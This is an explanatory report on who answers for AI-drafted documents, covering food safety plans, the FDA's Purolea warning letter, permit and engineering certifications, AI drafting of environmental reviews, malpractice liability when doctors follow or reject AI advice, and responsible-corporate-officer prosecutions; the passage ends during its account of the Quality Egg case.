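*Does ChatGPT Get Food Safety?* (Verburg-Hamlett, 2024), from the University of Idaho, tested what a small food business would get if it asked ChatGPT for a hazard analysis for raw milk as an ingredient, a policy on good manufacturing practices and a procedure for cleaning a Hobart mixer. Some of the results were promising and others fell well short.

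A follow-up bulletin, *Can Chatbots Develop Food-Safety Programs?*, came out in February 2026 but used GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, so its results are also out of date. Verburg-Hamlett asked the model for three documents that support a food safety plan. Each section of a document could earn one point if it was correct, half a point if it was potentially misleading and nothing if it was wrong, but many received 0.75. The questionnaire for approving suppliers scored 5.75 out of 7 (82.1 percent), the pest control programme 7.75 out of 9 (86.1 percent) and the internal audit policy 10.75 out of 11 (97.7 percent).

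The percentages are a poor guide to how dangerous the mistakes were. ChatGPT's pest control programme put bait stations along the inside walls of the factory and monitoring blocks in production areas. Verburg-Hamlett called this a critical inaccuracy, because both belong strictly outdoors and only live traps should go inside. The section containing this error lost half a point, the same as a section whose main fault was including the pest contractor's details, which would require revising the policy whenever the contractor changed. An owner told that the document was 86 percent accurate would not know that following it could put bait near food.

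Other faults were omissions. The supplier questionnaire asked whether allergen controls were in place but not which allergens the ingredient or the supplier's factory contained. It also asked for a HACCP plan, although many suppliers now need a food safety plan under the newer FDA rules. A reviewer could agree with every line of the questionnaire and still miss both problems.

ChatGPT did add a signature block to the questionnaire, in which the supplier's representative would confirm that the answers were "accurate and complete to the best of my knowledge". Neither federal rule requires that much of the person who signs a food safety plan.

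These were single runs, graded by one specialist, and a different prompt or a newer model might have done much better. More recently, *Can ChatGPT Reflect Professional HACCP Judgments?* (Konstantinidi, Stavropoulou and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers that 90 professionals in hospitality, food service, industry and consultancy gave to a questionnaire about HACCP with those ChatGPT 4.1 gave in the role of five different kinds of professional. This tests whether the model's answers resemble those of people in the trade, but a model whose answers matched theirs could still get the pH test wrong in a particular factory's plan.

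### The Purolea letter

The clearest sign of how the FDA treats unreviewed AI documents comes from drug manufacturing. Purolea Cosmetics Lab, in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. FDA investigators visited in October 2025 and found insects, filth and leaves inside, and a loading door that opened directly from the manufacturing area to the outdoors. The company had released products without testing them for microbes, and had not properly checked the identity of ingredients at high risk of containing a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings elsewhere.

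Purolea told the investigators that it had used AI agents to help comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which are the standing instructions for making and checking each product. In the resulting warning letter to the owner, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (April 2, 2026), FDA wrote that a company using AI to create documents must review them to make sure they are accurate and comply with the rules. Purolea's failure to do so violated 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a drug company's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting its procedures and specifications.

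The investigators also found that Purolea had shipped its drugs without process validation, which the FDA requires under 21 CFR 211.100 to show that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. According to the letter, the company said it did not know about the requirement because the AI agent "never told you it was required". The FDA did not accept this as an excuse and treated it as evidence of "overreliance" on AI.

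Ordinary proofreading can't catch the kind of error Purolea's answer describes. Every sentence the AI wrote could have been true, and the company would still have missed a legal requirement. Only someone who already knew roughly what the rules demand would have noticed. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer at Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, made a similar point in an interview with Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*. Richardson said the problem at Purolea was that nobody had reviewed the documents, and that "no one knows enough to know what AI is telling you is wrong". Richardson did not think the FDA objected to companies drafting documents with AI.

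Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. If it starts again and uses AI in this work, an "authorized human representative" of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations" from an AI agent. This would cover advice in a chat about which tests the law requires, as well as finished documents. But reviewing the AI's answers wouldn't reveal what the company had failed to ask. The FDA separately advised the company to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation, which seems more likely to catch such omissions.

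Purolea also had leaves on the floor and untested ingredients, which would have got it into trouble whoever or whatever wrote its documents. The letter's findings are the FDA's own, and no court has tested them. In NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026), the compliance consultant Asa Waldstein says it was the agency's fourth warning letter to mention AI and the first to discuss its use in quality systems in any detail. Waldstein expects auditors to look hard at AI-made quality documents unless humans have worked through the reasoning and signed them off, and thinks staff should be able to defend "the 'what and why'" of each one. The state medical boards' policy sets much the same test for doctors who follow an AI recommendation.

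No comparable case about a food safety plan has come to light. In such a case, the FDA would have to rely on Part 117, because the drug rules cited in the letter would not apply. An owner who argued that the chatbot never mentioned botulism would probably do no better than Purolea did, since Part 117 makes the company responsible for the hazard analysis and requires a qualified individual to prepare the plan or oversee its preparation. But the FDA might never learn that a chatbot was involved. It knew about Purolea's AI agents because the company told FDA investigators, and Part 117 doesn't require a food company to disclose who or what drafted its plan.

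## Who answers for AI-written permit applications and reviews?

The pepper company may need permits as well as a food safety plan. Suppose it wants to pipe its salty, acidic rinse water through a treatment pond and across a strip of federal land to a river. A company officer signs the discharge application, and a licensed engineer seals the drawings for the pond. After an environmental review, an Interior Department official signs the decision to let the pipe cross the land.

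AI could draft the documents for all three signers. Suppose the draft application lists the plant's average flow for the whole year, but the plant cans peppers for only ten weeks each autumn. During those weeks, the river would receive about five times the listed flow. Whether anyone catches the mistake depends partly on what each signer has promised to check.

### The applicant's certification

eCFR's *Signatories to permit applications and reports* (Title 40, section 122.22) sets the rules for water discharge permits. A "responsible corporate officer" must sign a company's application. This can be the president, a vice-president in charge of a principal business function, or a plant manager with authority over major investment and environmental compliance. Someone lower down, such as a superintendent, can sign later reports if the officer authorises it in writing and sends the authorisation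 to the regulator.

The rule also prescribes the wording of the certification. The signer certifies "under penalty of law" that the document and its attachments were "prepared under my direction or supervision", using a system meant to ensure that "qualified personnel" properly collected and assessed the information. Based on questioning the people who manage that system or who gathered the information, the signer also states that the information is "to the best of my knowledge and belief, true, accurate, and complete".

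The certification on a permit application covers both the truth of the contents and how the company produced them, so its signer promises much more than the owner who signs a food safety plan. The wording dates from the 1980s and is based on the assumption that people do the work. The officer who signs can ask an employee where a flow figure came from. If a chatbot chose the figure and no employee checked it, there may be nobody to ask. Questioning the chatbot wouldn't count, because the signer certifies an inquiry of "the person or persons" responsible.

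The certification wording is looser for the operating permits that large sources of air pollution need under the Clean Air Act. eCFR's *Permit applications* (Title 40, section 70.5) requires a "responsible official", usually a senior officer or the person who runs the plant, to certify that the contents are true, accurate and complete "based on information and belief formed after reasonable inquiry". EPA (2016) adds "under penalty of law" in its form for the permits it issues itself. The signer doesn't state who prepared the application or whether they were qualified, so an AI-written application fits this certification more easily.

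The same sentence appears on the certificate of compliance that these plants file every year. EHS Daily Advisor's *What is a compliance certification?* points out that the sentence is less simple than it seems because it's unclear what counts as a reasonable inquiry. Section 70.5 doesn't define the term, but it does require applicants to include the calculations behind their emissions figures, which the official can review. Applicants must also correct a mistake promptly once they become aware of it, although an official who doesn't recheck the application may never notice one.

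Under the Clean Water Act, knowingly making a false material statement in an application carries up to two years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000 for a first conviction. The Clean Air Act also allows up to two years in prison. An officer who honestly believed the AI's flow figure has probably not committed this crime. The legal risk would be greater for an officer who certified that qualified personnel had evaluated the data while knowing that only a chatbot had, even if every number was correct.

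### The engineer's seal

State laws generally require a licensed engineer to seal, sign and date engineering drawings submitted to a public authority. The seal means the engineer was in "responsible charge" of the work, which in most states means personal direction and control of it. An engineer may seal work that junior staff did under that control. Licensing boards have long disciplined engineers for "plan stamping", or sealing a finished design that somebody else produced.

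California's licensing rules require an engineer who signs a design to be able to answer questions from equally qualified engineers about the decisions in it, such as the choice of materials or the method of analysis, in enough detail to show that they made those decisions and understood them. State medical boards expect something similar of doctors who follow an AI recommendation. The engineering rule is stricter, because an engineer who only understood and agreed with the design would not meet it.

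The National Society of Professional Engineers' ethics board applied the idea to AI in Case 24-02. An engineer used one AI tool to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and a second, unfamiliar tool to produce plans for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report carefully against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory look. The client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features in the plans.

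The board criticised the engineer for giving the client's private information to the AI tool without permission, and it found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge of the plans. It did not object to AI drafting as such, and it saw no general duty to tell the client about it. The opinion is ethical guidance rather than a licensing decision, but a licensing board could easily reason the same way.

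The case was easy because the plans were visibly wrong and the engineer had barely looked at them. It would be harder to judge an engineer who asks software for a complete pond design, spends two days checking it and finds nothing to change. That is a serious review, but the software chose the dimensions, lining and bank slope, and the engineer only agreed. Under a strict reading of responsible charge, the engineer should at least have set the design criteria and rejected some alternatives.

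### Software that checks building plans

Building departments have also begun to use AI to check plans. After the January 2025 fires in Los Angeles, California offered the city and county Archistar's software, which compares drawings with local building and zoning codes so that homeowners can fix problems before they file. *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, by the environmental law firm Beveridge & Diamond, also mentions a project in Minnesota to streamline environmental permitting.

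Software is fairly well suited to checking plans because many code requirements are measurements, such as the distance between a house and the property boundary. But it can't determine from the drawings whether the engineer assumed the right kind of soil. Even when the software finds no violations, its report carries no signature, and the building official still issues the permit. Under the model building code that most American jurisdictions adopt in some form, a permit doesn't count as approval of any violation in the plans. If the software and the official both miss a mistake, the engineer who sealed the drawings is still responsible for it.

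### What the agency official signs

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before deciding on them. If the effects may be significant, the agency prepares an environmental impact statement, which can run to hundreds of pages. For smaller projects, such as the pepper company's pipe, a shorter environmental assessment is usually enough. NEPA's requirements are procedural, so an agency may still approve a mine after properly studying the damage it will do.

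The law assigns an environmental impact statement to a "responsible official", and an official also signs the decision that follows. Neither official has to certify that the contents are true. Under the Interior Department's 2025 handbook, an official certifies that the statement is a good-faith effort to cover the most important considerations within the legal page limit. Because this certification covers only priorities and effort, an official could honestly sign it even if the document contained many false figures.

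Since 2023, NEPA has also required agencies to let a project's sponsor prepare the document under the agency's supervision. The agency must evaluate it independently and take responsibility for its contents. In *DraftNEPABench*, Acharya, Lakha and colleagues expect this practice to grow. So the company seeking the permit may use AI to draft the review, while the agency is responsible for the text.

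### How well AI drafts an impact statement

The best-known federal tools come from PermitAI, a project at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory funded by the Department of Energy. Its SearchNEPA tool lets federal reviewers search more than 140,000 past documents and decisions in plain language, according to the lab's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026). The team also plans search functions to help companies and the public prepare permit documents.

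The laboratory and OpenAI built DraftNEPABench to measure how well AI can draft parts of an impact statement. Nineteen specialists with drafting experience wrote 102 tasks based on published statements. One task is to write five paragraphs on land use and visual resources at Los Alamos National Laboratory. For each task, the AI gets detailed instructions and the references used for the published section, about six on average.

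Acharya and colleagues gave the tasks to three coding agents, AI systems built for programming that can also open and search documents and revise their own drafts. Each agent wrote every section five times. Three AI models graded all the drafts from 1 to 5, where 3 means partially correct and 5 means fully correct and complete. Human specialists then graded drafts for 25 of the tasks.

| Agent and model | AI judges, accuracy | AI judges, clarity | AI judges, overall | Specialists, overall |
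|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 3.47 | 4.54 | 3.75 | 4.10 |
| Codex CLI (GPT-5) | 2.92 | 4.20 | 3.27 | 3.19 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2.62 | 3.90 | 2.90 | 3.43 |

The AI judges scored every agent more than a point higher for clarity than for accuracy. If they are right, a reviewer who relies on clumsy writing as a warning sign might miss errors. The specialists saw a much smaller gap, and none for Claude Code. However, they graded only the draft that the AI judges had ranked best of five, so an official who runs the tool once should expect a worse one. The specialist grading a draft had usually written the task too. Outside specialists checked a sample and broadly agreed with the grades, though they were somewhat stricter on accuracy.

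The specialists judged several of Claude Code's drafts to be as good as the published text or better. Some of Codex CLI's drafts would have taken longer to fix than to write from scratch. Some of the human originals also lacked citations or relied on outdated regulations. All three models date from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher.

The test leaves out much of the difficulty of a real review, because someone has already chosen the sources and specified the contents. OpenAI (2026) acknowledges this and warns that models may not flag incomplete or outdated source material unless told to. In the pepper company's case, an AI with only the application to work from would repeat the wrong flow. The specialists thought agents could save one to five hours on a subsection, or up to about 15 percent of drafting time. That saving seems modest compared with OpenAI's hope that average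 approval times will fall from months to weeks.

### The "human in the loop" at Interior

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum issued an order in 2025 to expand the department's use of AI, including in permitting. According to Beveridge & Diamond, the order says AI has already led to "streamlined environmental reviews" and requires a "human-in-the-loop" so that the department keeps oversight and accountability. The phrase is common in AI policy but guarantees very little by itself, because it covers both a biologist who compares each paragraph on bats with the survey data and a manager who only clicks "approve" on the finished file.

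The schedule also affects how much that person can check. Under Interior's emergency procedures, staff have 14 days to complete an environmental assessment and 28 days for a full impact statement, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Tracker*. Interior chose the 14-day procedure for the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah, where the assessment would typically have taken a year. AI could help staff meet such a deadline by drafting text in minutes, but a person would still need as much time to read the sources.

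Outsiders also have fewer chances to spot mistakes early. The Bureau of Land Management, the Interior agency that would handle the pepper company's pipe, has stopped publishing certain draft impact statements for comment. Georgetown Law's *The Two Speeds of NEPA Review at Burgum’s DOI* describes this as a break with 46 years of standard practice. The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) finalized the department's relaxed 2025 rules with minor changes.

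### False citations so far

There seems to be no well-documented case yet of a false AI citation or AI-invented fact in a permit application or an environmental review. This is weak evidence that none exist, because applicants and agencies often don't disclose AI use, and a wrong figure looks the same whether a person or AI produced it. Inside Climate News' *Error in a Recent BLM Lease Sale Has Wyoming Residents Concerned* reported a problem with the table behind the Bureau of Land Management's claim that all 284 parcels in an oil and gas sale had a "high preference" for leasing. Nothing public links that error to AI, and people made similar mistakes before chatbots existed.

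*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five related cases in which AI-generated text or citations got into official or quasi-official documents around the world. In a Canadian climate trial, one of the government's expert witnesses admitted using ChatGPT to help compile sources and failing to validate one of them, according to The Energy Mix's *Expert’s Credibility Questioned After AI-Generated Sources Surface in Youth Climate Trial* (2026).

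The closest American case concerns grants. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services began requiring teen pregnancy programmes to teach "body literacy", and supported the idea with seven footnotes. Several counties and organisations sued. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that Kate Talmor, one of their lawyers, looked up every citation. Two of the articles did not exist. Three more citations named real authors, but the journals they listed had never published the articles, and the similar articles Talmor could find didn't support the department's claims.

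Judge Christopher Cooper wrote in August 2026 that the department's false citations were "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He didn't need to establish that AI had written them, because the department had to give a reasoned basis for its new conditions and studies that don't exist can't supply one. Everyone who approved the notices missed the false footnotes, and an opponent with a reason to look found them.

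### Would an AI-drafted statement survive in court?

People who object to a federal approval can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law Cooper applied. A court may set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for instance because the agency ignored an important problem or contradicted its own evidence. In NEPA cases, judges ask whether the agency took a "hard look" at the environmental consequences. An error in the record isn't always enough to win, because the court must also consider whether the error did any harm.

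In May 2025, the Supreme Court made these cases harder to win. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, about a railway to carry crude oil out of Utah, the Court told judges to defer substantially to an agency's choices about what an impact statement covers and in how much detail. It added that a court need not overturn a project's approval because of a flawed statement, at least if there is no reason to think a better one might have led the agency to reject the project.

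An agency defending an AI-drafted statement would rely heavily on that ruling. It could also point out that consultants have drafted impact statements for decades, and that an official who adopts a consultant's text makes it the agency's own. Under a 1941 Supreme Court precedent, judges normally don't examine an official's thinking, including how carefully the official read the file before signing, unless there are strong signs of bad faith. Cigna's doctors have no such protection, and the time they spent on each denial is central to the case against the company.

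Saren (2025) makes the case against AI drafts in *Using AI in NEPA Review*, arguing that an agency hasn't taken a hard look if it can't explain how a model reached its conclusions, or if it accepts them without human scrutiny. In Saren's example, an agency whose model predicts that an offshore wind farm poses a "minimal" risk to migrating birds would have to show which factors produced that result, such as the season or the lighting on the turbines, and keep records of the data and settings behind each run.

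This argument is convincing when a model makes predictions, because the prediction is itself the evidence. It matters less when a language model summarises a published bird survey, because a judge can compare the summary with the survey without knowing how the software chose its words. DraftNEPABench mostly tests this second kind of work, where the agency's main risk is an ordinary factual mistake.

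Opponents could also argue that NEPA doesn't let an agency delegate its analysis to a machine at all. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide what a statute means without deferring to the agency, so Saren thinks the outcome may depend on whether a court treats the use of AI as a question of law or of technical judgement. But an agency whose staff had really reviewed the draft could reply that it had used AI only to write the text and had done the analysis itself.

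Challenges to specific errors seem more likely to succeed. NEPA now explicitly requires agencies to use reliable data and to ensure the scientific integrity of their analysis, and relying on an invented study violates both requirements. A court following *Seven County* would probably let an approval stand if the study supported only a passing remark about traffic noise, but the approval would be at serious risk of being overturned if the study was the main evidence that a mine wouldn't contaminate a town's wells.

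Agencies still lose some lawsuits over their approvals. *Powder River Basin Resource Council v. U.S. Dept. of the Interior* (2026), in Environmental Law Reporter, reports that in February 2026 Judge Tanya Chutkan ruled for environmental groups that had challenged the bureau's approval of an oil project in Wyoming. The ruling faulted how the bureau had dismissed alternatives with slower drilling or lower greenhouse gas emissions. The suit dates from 2022 and was not about AI, but an AI draft that dismissed an alternative in one fluent sentence, without giving reasons, would have the same weakness.

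No court seems to have ruled yet on a challenge to an impact statement on the grounds that AI drafted it. Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn agency actions associated with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Beveridge & Diamond advises companies to make sure that agencies document and properly supervise their use of AI. Companies have good reason to care because they may have to stop building if they lose an approval, while the official who signed the defective review rarely pays anything.

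### What each signer could catch

The pepper company's officer is the best placed of the three to notice the wrong flow. Anyone who runs the plant knows that it cans only in autumn, and one call to the person in charge of the rinse tanks would settle what the flow should be. But the officer may be responsible for a dozen sites and know little about water chemistry. If the AI had used an outdated limit for salt, the officer would probably have to take someone else's word on whether the limit was right.

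The engineer can check in more depth but over a narrower scope. Sizing a treatment pond requires asking about the busiest week, so an engineer who really controls the design would almost certainly learn about the canning season. They can also redo the calculations by hand or with different software. But the seal covers the drawings, and the engineer may never see the discharge application. They may also rely on other firms' soil tests and surveys.

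The Interior official sees the most documents but knows the least about the plant. With enough time, the official's staff can open every citation and ask a hydrologist whether the conclusions make sense. They have little reason to doubt a plausible annual average, and in a 14-day review they probably won't visit the plant during canning season. They might still find the error by comparing the application with the engineer's drawings, where a pond built for the autumn peak would look far too big for the stated flow. AI could usefully do this sort of tedious comparison for them.

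## When is the person who signed personally liable?

If all three of the pepper company's signers miss the wrong flow, an investigator can tell from their names whom to question, but the signers may not be personally liable. A signer who took reasonable care and still missed the mistake isn't liable for negligence. In a food or drug prosecution, an executive can be guilty without having signed or read the document. The signature itself matters most when someone knowingly signs a false statement.

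### Why hold the signer responsible?

The case for individual liability is clearest when a doctor signs an AI summary that says a healthy man in his twenties has angina. The doctor has the training to see that the entry is odd, and colleagues and pharmacists act on the record because a licensed person signed it. The doctor is also the last person who can stop the error before it reaches the patient. The developer has never met the patient, and the hospital's managers will probably never open the file. If the doctor isn't held liable, responsibility falls on people who had no chance to catch the error.

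Another argument concerns what signers choose to know. If they were liable only for errors they knew about, the safest course would be to sign without reading. Arent Fox's *Corporate Officers Receive Prison Sentences in Case Involving Adulterated Food* quotes a version of this argument about food executives, who would have an "incentive to insulate themselves from information" about violations. (Whether the threat of liability really makes people check better is an empirical question.)

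Signers have also usually accepted the job. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a food executive's conviction in 1975, writing that the law demanded no more than the public could expect of people who "voluntarily assume positions of authority" in such businesses. That description fits a company president better than a junior doctor whose hospital has just installed an AI scribe.

### When a doctor follows or rejects the AI's advice

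Suppose a cancer patient could receive either the standard dose of a drug or an unusual one. One dose would help and the other would injure the patient. An AI system recommends a dose, and the doctor decides whether to follow the recommendation. Courts have decided very few cases about medical AI, so the answers below apply ordinary American malpractice principles.

| AI recommends | Was the AI right? | Doctor | Patient | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
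|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Yes | Follows | Recovers | No, there is no injury |
| Standard dose | Yes | Rejects | Injured | Yes, for departing from the standard of care |
| Standard dose | No | Follows | Injured | No, competent doctors give this dose |
| Standard dose | No | Rejects | Recovers | No, there is no injury |
| Unusual dose | Yes | Follows | Recovers | No, there is no injury |
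| Unusual dose | Yes | Rejects | Injured | Probably not, at present |
| Unusual dose | No | Follows | Injured | Probably, at present |
| Unusual dose | No | Rejects | Recovers | No, there is no injury |

The AI's advice doesn't change whether the doctor is liable. A doctor who gives the standard dose is safe from liability, and one who gives an unusual dose risks liability if it harms the patient. A doctor worried about lawsuits would therefore use the AI only to confirm what they already planned to do, and ignore it when it suggested something new.

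Two of the answers could change as AI becomes routine. If competent doctors come to rely on a well-tested system, following its advice to give an unusual dose may become accepted practice, which would give the doctor a defence even if the patient was injured. A doctor who rejects correct advice and gives the standard dose will probably stay protected for longer, because American courts usually accept a method that a respectable minority of doctors still use.

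Real cases would be messier. Doctors choose between probabilities, and the patient has to prove that the other dose would have prevented the injury.

### Can a doctor refuse to follow a better machine?

Some AI systems are now more accurate than the average doctor at particular diagnostic tasks. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) concludes that a doctor does not breach the duty of care in English law just by declining to defer to such a system.

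English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did and whether that opinion has a logical basis. They don't hold a doctor liable just for making the wrong choice. Berz argues that a machine's average accuracy is only one consideration, alongside the severity of the possible harm and the cost of avoiding it. A system can outperform doctors on average but do worse than them for patients with rare conditions or from groups underrepresented in its training data. An individual doctor may also be better than the average doctor the system outperformed.

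Berz would expect a doctor to follow an AI recommendation, or give a good reason not to, only if regulators have approved the system, it suits the patient, and either a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it or ordinary practice has accepted it. The doctor must also be able to understand in clinical terms why the system made the recommendation, for example by seeing which part of a scan influenced it most. Even then, the doctor could refuse because the patient was unlike those the system was built for.

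The point about better-than-average doctors is the weakest part of the argument. Berz explains that negligence law uses a common standard partly to spare courts from measuring each defendant's ability. If being better than average excused doctors for rejecting a correct warning, many would claim to be better than average, and courts would have to measure their ability.

The requirement for an explanation is also debatable. Doctors prescribe drugs without knowing every detail of the trials, because they trust the approval system. Berz replies that the testing of medical AI does not yet give them the same assurance. That is a good reason for caution now, but better trials could weaken it. Michael Froomkin and colleagues, whom Berz cites, predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would eventually require doctors to use machines in some areas of diagnosis where the machines are demonstrably better.

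Doctors can also be negligent by following AI. In Berz's example, a doctor stops investigating because a tool has not flagged a brain tumour, and the delay causes irreversible harm. Relying on the tool would normally be reasonable if NICE recommended it, but might not be if the patient's symptoms pointed to a tumour anyway, or if the doctor used it for a kind of case it wasn't designed for.

### When the AI writes the record

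Berz's article doesn't cover generative tools such as AI scribes, and the table of doses doesn't fit them well either. The test for a false entry in a medical record is whether a competent doctor would have caught it, because a false entry is not an alternative treatment that some doctors favour. A doctor should notice a false entry of angina in the record of a man in his twenties. But even a careful doctor might miss a drug name that differs by two letters from the right one, and might not be negligent for signing the incorrect note.

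Guidance can affect what a court expects of the person who signed. According to Berz, English judges treat clinical guidelines as evidence of reasonable practice and expect a doctor who departs from them to explain why. NHS England's guidance on AI scribes covers the use of software rather than the treatment of disease. A patient's lawyer could still cite its instruction to check every note, and a doctor who had never opened the draft would have little to say in reply.

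The patient still has to prove that the note was wrong, which is harder if the hospital has deleted the recording. Berz argues that courts can draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep evidence. In one English case, an employer had not carried out mandatory noise assessments, so the court looked more favourably on the worker's evidence. In another, a missing call log did not count against the defendant, who had no duty to preserve it. This principle may not help patients much, because NHS England lets organisations delete a scribe's recording after sign-off.

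### What mock jurors think of following AI

In American malpractice trials, jurors with no medical training usually decide whether a doctor acted reasonably. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how these jurors might view AI advice. They gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a doctor accepts or rejects the advice and the patient is harmed.

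In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. In every version, a woman with ovarian cancer got worse after her doctor chose a chemotherapy dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

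The Americans gave an average rating of 5.45 to a doctor who followed the AI's advice to give the standard dose, and 4.74 to one who rejected that advice and gave an unusual dose. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, they rated a doctor who followed the advice (5.16) and one who rejected it (5.03) about the same. So jurors judged the unusual dose less harshly if an AI had recommended it, although the doctor would probably be liable either way under ordinary malpractice principles. The German physicians were more lenient overall, but they also gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose.

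Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law doesn't necessarily discourage doctors from using AI. This may be too optimistic, because a doctor deciding whether to follow unusual AI advice must also consider the expert witnesses and a judge who may decide the case before it reaches a jury.

### What mock jurors think of missing what the AI found

*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes the first experiment by Brown's Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits over something a radiologist missed on a scan, a brain bleed in one and a chest abnormality that turned out to be lung cancer in the other. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One didn't mention AI. In the other four, the AI had either found the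 problem or missed it too, and participants either did or didn't learn how often the AI was wrong.

Bernstein and colleagues used the brain bleed again in their second experiment, in 2026. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that they recruited 282 people and that the AI had correctly flagged the scan in both versions. The radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's result in one version, and both before and after seeing it in the other. The radiologist never found the bleed, and the patient received a drug that made it worse and suffered irreversible brain damage.

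| What mock jurors read about the missed brain bleed | Study | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 2025 | about 56% |
| AI missed it too | 2025 | 50% |
| AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | 2025 | about 33% |
| AI found it | 2025 | 72.9% |
| AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan once | 2026 | about 75% (106 of 142) |
| AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the result | 2026 | about 53% (74 of 140) |

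In the lung cancer case, 78.7 percent of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer, again more than when the AI and the radiologist agreed (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). Jurors who were told the AI's error rates were less likely to blame the radiologist. Bernstein suspects that many people assume AI gets everything right, so a reminder that it raises false alarms makes a doctor who overruled it look less careless.

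The figures for the second experiment come from AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Reading the scan twice brought the radiologist's liability risk back to roughly what it had been with no AI, although the patient suffered the same injury. Jurors may have valued a first opinion that the AI could not have influenced, or they may have given credit for the extra work. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the radiologist who first read the scan without the AI also read it more times.

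These results give radiologists a reason to agree with any alarm the AI raises. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm may order an unnecessary scan, which costs money and worries the patient but is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit.

Mock juries can't show how often real radiologists would lose in court. The participants read a short story and answered questions online. They didn't hear rival experts argue over the scan or deliberate with other jurors. They also knew from the start that the AI had been right, while a radiologist at work sees alarms without knowing which are false. Most malpractice cases settle before trial, and the experiments don't measure how often injured patients sue. The experiments are better evidence of which way AI sways jurors than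 of how much. A lawyer deciding whether to settle might still reasonably use them, since there are so few real verdicts.

### Executives who didn't know

Doctors can avoid liability in negligence by showing that they took reasonable care. American food and drug law is harsher. Shipping adulterated food across state lines is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in prison, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant knew about the problem. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, this liability applies to executives personally as well as to their companies.

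The doctrine comes mainly from two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the defendants were a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label, and the company's president. The jury convicted the president but could not agree on whether the company was guilty. An appeals court reversed his conviction, but the Supreme Court reinstated it, reasoning that a company can act only through individuals. The Court accepted that the law might punish someone "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

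In *United States v. Park* (1975), the defendant was the president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the FDA wrote to Park about insanitary conditions at a Philadelphia warehouse. In 1971 it found rodents in an Acme warehouse in Baltimore, and they were still there when inspectors returned in 1972. Park said he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could not have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

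The Supreme Court upheld the conviction and said prosecutors must prove that the violation occurred, that the executive's position gave them the responsibility and authority to prevent it or promptly correct it, and that they failed to do so. A senior job title alone is not enough. An executive can also argue that they were powerless to prevent the violation, because the law does not require what is "objectively impossible". They have to offer some evidence of this, but the government must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that they had the power to act.

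Under this doctrine, power within the company matters more than expertise or a signature. Suppose the pepper company's chatbot-written plan tells workers to test the brine too early, and botulinum toxin forms in some of the jars. The owner had the authority to have someone check the test, so blaming the AI would probably work no better than blaming "dependable subordinates" did for Park. That defence would be even weaker if the owner had caught the chatbot making a similar mistake before. The outside consultant who oversaw the plan understood the science but could not stop the production line, so might have a better defence.

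### Prison for a crime without intent

Park's fines came to $250, but executives can also go to prison. Jack DeCoster and his son Peter ran Quality Egg, whose eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010 that may have made up to 56,000 people ill. Both pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour as responsible corporate officers. The trial judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. The Eighth Circuit (2016), a federal appeals court, upheld the prison terms by two votes to one.

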